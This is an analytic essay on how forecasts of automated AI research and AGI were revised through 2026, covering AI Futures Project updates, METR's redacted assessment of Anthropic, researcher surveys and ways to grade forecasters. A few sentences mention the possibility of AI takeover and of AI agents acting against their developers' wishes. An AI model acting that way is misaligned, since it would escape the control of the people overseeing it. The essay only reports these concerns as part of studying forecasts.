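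In August the forecasters raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, and they also changed what they were grading. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 as out of date, and they split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. These choices are defensible for measuring the current pace, but readers can't tell from the totals alone how much of the rise came from faster progress. Regrading the February list with August data would separate the effect of faster progress from the effect of changing the list.

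Their August review also found errors in predictions that weren't numerical. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen, and AI Futures Project calls its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion its biggest error. The scenario put Chinese developers about six months behind the leader, close to the estimate of about seven months from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters graded their own work, but they published the underlying estimates in a spreadsheet, so others can regrade it.

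### The dates from April 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project's headline dates have moved both earlier and later, and the milestone they refer to has also changed. The table lists each milestone separately and does the same for the two longest-serving forecasters.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
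| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The Automated Coder is the easiest of the three milestones and the Superhuman AI Researcher is the hardest. According to the April post, Lifland moved from early 2032, not mid-2032, so his shift that spring was either a year and a half or two years. The August update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. Then, in less than three months, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward by at least a year, and Lifland moved his by about three years.

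### Why the model moved by five years in December 2025

The five-year delay to the superhuman coder is the difference between two models run with Lifland's median inputs. His personal forecast moved only about half as far. He had never fully trusted the old model, which by his account gave December 2028, and had put the milestone in 2030 himself. The gap between the models also shrinks to three and a quarter years if the old one assumes exponential rather than faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons.

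AI Futures Project splits the five years like this:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments | About 1 year |

The two-year item corrects mistakes in the old equations. They implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research and then stopped improving, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. They also overestimated how much AI would speed up research at intermediate levels of ability. Fixing the interpolation bug found after titotal's critique made up about half of that second correction. The rest came from choosing a less optimistic way to interpolate between the AI of the day and the milestone.

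The forecasters moved their date five years later mostly because they found that their old equations were too optimistic, rather than because AI progress had disappointed. They attribute only 0.6 of those years, or 12%, to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than they had expected, and that figure does not account for Opus 4.5's strong 50% time horizon.

### April and August 2026

Measurements mattered more in April, when Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time because of METR's new task suite and the latest models, which continued the fast trend of 2024 and 2025. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, but that change was a judgement, made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

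A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Starting from one hour, the old requirement of three years (6,000 working hours) is 12.6 doublings away, and the new requirement of one year is 11. With the doubling time also cut from 5.5 months to four, the wait falls from 69 months to 44. If the doubling time changes first, it accounts for 19 months of the 25-month reduction and the lower requirement for six. If the requirement changes first, the doubling time accounts for 16 and the requirement for nine. Any division of a revision by cause depends on the order in this way, so the whole-year figures from December are less exact than they look.

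In August the forecasters became more confident because the three anchors agreed, but their dates changed little. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of the grading of AI 2027, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

### November 2026 and a single measurement

The biggest cause of the November revision was an outside estimate, by METR, of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Lifland and colleagues converted this estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

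If the estimate is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The 4% forecast scores 3.2 on this rule, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast. This was a serious miss, and the forecasters acknowledged that the result was surprising given their model. They checked the model's inputs and equations for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions about where it lay.

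They used several methods to get new dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
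| Uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the data comes from Anthropic. If its benchmark scores overstate the acceleration or its staff overstate their uplift, the same error would make several of these dates too early. The earliest date is also the least robust, since it comes from a small fraction of runs that were outliers in a model now known to be wrong. When the forecasters also required runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

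Keeping only the matching runs treats METR's estimate as a fact, whereas a more cautious reader could treat it as evidence. A prior chance of 4% means odds of 24 to 1 against, so the 1.7-fold acceleration would become more likely than not only if METR's findings were more than 24 times as probable with the acceleration as without it. The estimate is unlikely to be such strong evidence, because it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and included a guess about AI's share.

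But a forecaster doesn't have to accept the 4%. Suppose one saw a one-in-three chance that the August model badly underestimated AI's effect, and thought a better model would have given the acceleration a 30% chance. The prior is then two-thirds of 4% plus one-third of 30%, or about 13%, and evidence only seven times as probable under the faster account is enough to raise it to about 50%. How much someone should have revised their forecast in November therefore depends heavily on how much they had trusted the August model.

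The revision also fits poorly with the grading. Lifland and colleagues say the acceleration implied by METR is five months ahead of AI 2027, yet in August they had put overall progress behind the scenario, and in February uplift had been the slowest of the main measures. There may have been a real surge, or the earlier estimates may have been poor, since no outsider had examined the effect inside Anthropic in such detail before METR's visit. Naam's figures, by contrast, suggest that progress is behind the scenario, at least for finished work. He calculates that the scenario's 80% horizon is more than 100 times as long as those he infers from real tasks at OpenAI and Google, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

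### Kokotajlo's conditions for changing his mind

In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed the information he would look for and how he would probably respond to it. Readers can use such a list to check whether a later revision follows from what the forecaster said beforehand.

| Evidence | Planned response | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends, especially time horizons | Earlier dates if the pace holds or rises | The pace held, and at Anthropic it rose |
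| A reliable trend in coding uplift | Refit the model, perhaps rebuild it around uplift | He gave uplift the most weight in August, using staff surveys |
| AI revenue | Earlier if it grows fourfold or more in 2026, later if twofold or less | Anthropic's grew more than fivefold between November 2025 and May 2026 |
| How performance rises with time spent on a task | A large change in either direction | It played no part in his April or August explanation |

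He had thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as developers ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. No slowdown had appeared by autumn 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reproduces a METR chart showing the yearly gain of Anthropic's models rising from about 15 points to about 29. Under his own rule, this was a reason to move his forecast dates earlier.

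The uplift condition is harder to grade. He wanted a reliable trend, ideally from a good study every six months, but got a few company surveys with different samples. In August he made the change he had planned, though the evidence did not yet meet the standard he had set.

Only the revenue condition included numbers. The December post put frontier AI company revenue at about $20 billion a year, and by May 2026 Anthropic's alone was running at more than $47 billion, which ruled out the twofold growth that would have lengthened his timeline. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. That shortfall doesn't change the conclusion, because a company can miss an ambitious projection and still grow quickly, but it weakens any argument that treats Anthropic as typical.

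Kokotajlo therefore revised his forecast in the direction he had promised. The list can't show whether he revised it by the right amount, because he hadn't said how many months each result would shift it.

### Updating too late or too far

Others revised their views in the same weeks. According to thezvi in *AI #194*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once made a well-known case for a slow takeoff, now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His statement is about losing control of AI, so it shouldn't be averaged with dates for an automated researcher. It is also hard to grade, because a "material" risk could mean 3% or 30%, and a year without a takeover would be compatible with both.

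Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks many of these people were correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm it. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration by a factor of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

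The objection is partly right. A forecaster who gave even moderate weight to the company's figure of 1.5 should have revised their forecast in September, which would have made the November jump smaller. The AI Futures Project publishes about once a quarter, so its schedule explains some of the suddenness. But Anthropic has an interest in how people see its progress, and forecasters had little reason to trust its staff surveys. A forecaster who doubted the company had good reason to revise again when outsiders with access to its records reached a similar number.

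Mowshowitz also believes that some people have now gone too far. He thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. So his complaint about slow learners is compatible with a later date than theirs.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts the findings as evidence about automating AI research, but they don't cover the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. People with long timelines mostly dispute that step, because they expect a shortage of data in other fields to hold AI back. The November forecast for the more general AI therefore rests partly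 on an assumption METR didn't test. Tadepalli also suspects that faster growth in compute for experiments, as distinct from training, drove some of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7.

### When revision shows learning

We should expect forecasters to revise often as they get new evidence. But revision can also keep a forecast from ever being marked wrong, if a new date always replaces the old one before anyone records the miss. A few checks on the record help distinguish these two kinds of revision.

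Revisions shouldn't be predictable. If a forecaster gives an event 30% today and is sure they will give it 40% next month, they already have reason to say 40% now. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that private information pushed him towards shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited it within about three months. He may have wanted to avoid acting on information he couldn't share or hadn't checked. Even so, part of the April revision was foreseeable in December, and readers who used the December date were relying on a forecast that Kokotajlo already expected to move earlier.

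The size of a forecaster's revisions can also show whether they overreact to news. If a forecaster reasons consistently and starts at probability p, the squared changes in their probability until the question is settled add up to p × (1 − p) on average. Starting from 20%, that is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20%, and then to 0 when the event doesn't happen has a total of 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, more than twice the average. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this on most questions is overreacting. The test requires a series of probabilities for one fixed event, so it can't be applied to a series of headline years that switches from coders to researchers.

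A forecaster's grade should include their old forecasts as well as their latest one. Suppose someone puts the chance of an event at 10% in each of the first two quarters of a year, 20% in the third and 60% in the fourth, and then it happens. The squared error of their last forecast is 0.16, but the average over the year is 0.61, which better measures how useful their advice was to people who had to plan in spring.

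The November forecast can fail early. If no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by March 2027, the method that gave February will have missed on an outcome it gave even odds, which is weak evidence against it. By October, the straight-line dates will have passed too. A substantial deliberate slowdown would invalidate the test because the forecast assumes there won't be one, and the forecasters themselves are calling for a pause.

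Mowshowitz expects critics to say that everyone who took 2027 seriously is discredited if little happens that year. He thinks those people should lose some credibility, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others put Hillary Clinton at 99%, would have lost if Clinton had won. A reader can calculate how much trust to shift. Suppose one person gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 65% chance and another gives it 5%, and the reader starts out trusting them equally. If it doesn't arrive, the reader should favour the second person by 95 to 35, or a little under three to one. If it does, the reader should favour the first by 65 to 5, or 13 to one.

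## When a date has to be taken on trust

It takes years to see from forecasters' results whether they deserve trust, and most people see only a date and its source, such as a survey, a forecasting website or a company's chief executive. Even without the reasoning behind a date, a reader can often find out how people arrived at it.

### Surveys of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI academics about two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence, which they forecast for 2047, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour, which they forecast for 2116, means that for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should become feasible no later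 than high-level machine intelligence, yet the respondents put it about 70 years later.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before estimating a date for full automation, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought of such a job will probably name a later year. A reader who wants to defer to these researchers has to choose between their two answers, and the dates alone give no reason to prefer either.

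An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a gap in the same direction among people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied, out of 1,634 contacted, gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20 years. The 20-year figure matters more to anyone making plans, but a headline that gives only the 122-year figure leaves it out.

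Answers also change a lot between surveys. The 50% date for full automation was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 a year later, which suggests that respondents had no firm basis for either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers in 2019 put human-level AI at 2060. A small group who had also answered an earlier survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. The shift wasn't statistically significant. If it was real, the group may have decided that the last steps were harder than they had thought, or may not have connected the nearer milestones with the distant one.

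The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Headlines can easily omit that condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this calculation is only roughly valid for medians. Their unconditional median is therefore later than 2050.

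### Forecasting websites

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, so its forecasts can reflect news much faster than a survey's can. In late July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 people, and the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900. The date for weakly general AI had been moving later, while the AI Futures Project was moving its dates earlier.

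The two movements don't necessarily conflict. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a kind of Turing test and an old video game. Its date therefore depends partly on whether anybody runs all those tests on the same system. If nobody does, the median can move later while AI improves quickly. Someone who sees only the median can't tell whether this happened or whether forecasters became less impressed with AI.

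### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and internal research data months before anyone else. They also have reason to impress investors and influence regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weren't faking their concern. That is plausible, but sincere people can still get a date wrong, especially if most of their colleagues share their expectations.

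It is also hard to know which way a commercial interest distorts a claim. An early date may attract investors, and Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. A reader who lowered Anthropic's estimate to correct for exaggeration would have moved further from METR's.

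Predictions whose deadlines have passed are a better guide. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would write all code for software engineers within a year (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). That August, Anthropic's engineers reported that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks to AI. In May 2026, two months after the deadline, Anthropic said that by its own count Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged. The prediction failed even at Anthropic, where it had an unusually good chance of coming true, though it correctly suggested that AI would soon write most of the code at a leading AI company.

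Vaguer claims are harder to grade. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* lists predictions so that people can check them later. One commenter argued that a claim about AI matching Nobel Prize winners covered only tasks that would take a prizewinner hours, days, or perhaps weeks. Prize-winning discoveries take years, so the claim could come true without AI making one.

### What old predictions can teach

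Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s. They assigned a single date for human-level AI to each of the 95 that gave a timeline. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that expert predictions contradicted one another, were no better than those of non-experts, and looked like earlier predictions that had already failed. They found no evidence for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

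The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions. Its label "expert authority" covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so an expert who gave an argument or a model could count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong produced a new comparison:

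| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who already think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show which group is right. But it does mean a survey's result depends on whom the organizers reach. In one survey from 2012 and 2013, 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited AI authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Dates quoted in the news may also be too early, because people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions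 Dataset*.

Armstrong and Sotala's advice on judging predictions doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. They first turn a prediction into something people could observe. Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is already in that form, but a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 is useless until someone works out what would count as one. Next they look for hidden assumptions. Finding the assumption that two experts disagree about makes it easier to see whether either is an expert on that question. They are wary of predictions that rely on the predictor's status, because nobody else can examine the insight behind them.

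They also distinguished timelines from plans, which are claims that a particular project will succeed if someone carries it out. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an AI researcher is partly a plan. The company can bring the date closer by spending more, and it decides what counts as success.

A follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known cases and concluded that models do better than expert judgement. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and the paper used the old dataset, before Grace found the error. Its broader claim that experts are unreliable therefore needs more caution than its case studies do.

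### Deferring to forecasters or inspecting their reasoning

Few readers have time to rerun a model with 33 parameters, follow chip sales and learn how METR fits its curves. People rely on medical specialists without checking their work, and it can be reasonable to rely on AI forecasters in the same way.

Averaging many opinions also removes some errors. Suppose 774 people, the number who answered the 2023 question on full automation, each misjudge a date by about 30 years in a random direction. Their average will typically be wrong by only about one year (30 / √774). This works only if their errors are independent. If they are correlated, the formula becomes

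typical error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where s is the typical individual error, n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.25, the average of the same 774 people is typically wrong by 15 years, and asking a million more would hardly help. The wording of a question can cause this kind of error, because everybody reads the same words.

Forecasts from late 2026 are probably correlated too. thezvi notes that METR's report on Anthropic moved many people towards shorter timelines. Ten forecasters who name 2027 after reading it therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasters would.

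Readers who follow every step of a model's calculation may trust the result too much, even if several steps are guesses. The AI 2027 timeline model was public and detailed, yet it contained a bug that made its median nine months too early. Someone who ignored the model and took a middle date from several forecasters would have been less exposed to that mistake.

A reader who knows the reasoning behind a forecast can tell which new evidence matters to it. Suppose one forecaster says 2028 and another says 2040. Their average is 2034, a year that both may consider unlikely. If they disagree because one expects spending on chips to level off, company budgets would help show who is right. If they disagree about whether an AI that can do month-long tasks could replace a programming team, a trial of such an AI would help instead.

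A reader who knows the parts of a forecast can also defer to different people on each part. Lenders probably know more than machine-learning researchers about whether borrowing can keep funding data centres, while the researchers know more about training methods. A survey that collects only dates mixes each person's knowledge of one part with their guesses about the others. Deferring on each part separately relies on experts only where they have relevant knowledge, though somebody still has to combine their answers.

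### The redactions in METR's report

Readers can examine the parts of a forecast only if someone publishes the evidence. This is a serious problem for the November 2026 dates, because outsiders cannot see most of the METR assessment that strongly influenced them.

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted information. But it couldn't always explain what was missing, because some descriptions would have revealed the redacted information itself. METR told readers that they must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

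Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and except where METR noted otherwise, none of them had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. But that report was about whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, which is far less useful to a company's competitors than an explanation of why its models are improving faster.

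Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that what drives the speedup was "commercially sensitive" and that revealing it could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and wrote that Anthropic was still weighing the costs and benefits.

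The safety argument is plausible, since rivals could copy a list of the most effective new training methods. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for any particular redaction. The safety argument is weaker for summary figures. Anthropic could publish how fast its compute for experiments grew in each period, which would help test Tadepalli's suspicion that this growth drove some of the acceleration, and competitors would learn little about its methods.

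Readers have good reasons to trust METR. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and in May 2026 it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. However, METR needs the companies' cooperation to see their data, and even independent researchers can misread it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it. Brinsa attributes the central estimate of a twofold acceleration to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

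Armstrong and Sotala made an honest mistake, and Grace could find it four years later because they had published their data. The public loses this kind of check when evidence stays private, as it does in the redacted part of METR's work.

Readers can still check some of it:

- They can recalculate the trend in benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models.
- They can see how much METR's estimate changes with the method, because METR published the range.
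- If Anthropic releases the models it finished training between July and October 2026, outsiders can test whether they are as capable as their reported scores imply.
- They can compare METR's findings with the analysis that Anthropic has promised to publish.

None of these would reveal how much of the acceleration AI caused. To find that out, someone else would have to see the private evidence. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second group of evaluators could also repeat the analysis confidentially, which might catch a mistake without helping competitors. The public would still have to trust somebody, but an error would go unnoticed only if both groups missed it.

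Similar restrictions will apply at OpenAI, which signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a statement by one of them, Apollo Research, describing its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

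### Questions to ask about a date

A reader who has only a date and a name can still ask:

- What exactly is supposed to happen, and did the forecaster give a different date when someone worded the question differently?
- Is the date a forecast, a company's target, or a forecast that assumes AGI will arrive by some later year?
- What chance does the forecaster give to a date ten years earlier, and to the event never happening?
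- If the date comes from a survey, whom did the organizers contact, and how many replied?
- Do other people who name the same year rely on the same data?
- Has the forecaster seen private evidence, and has anyone independent examined it?
- What does the forecaster gain if people believe the date?
- What did the same person predict for a year that has already passed?
- What should people be able to observe within the next year if the date is right, and which result would make the forecaster change it?
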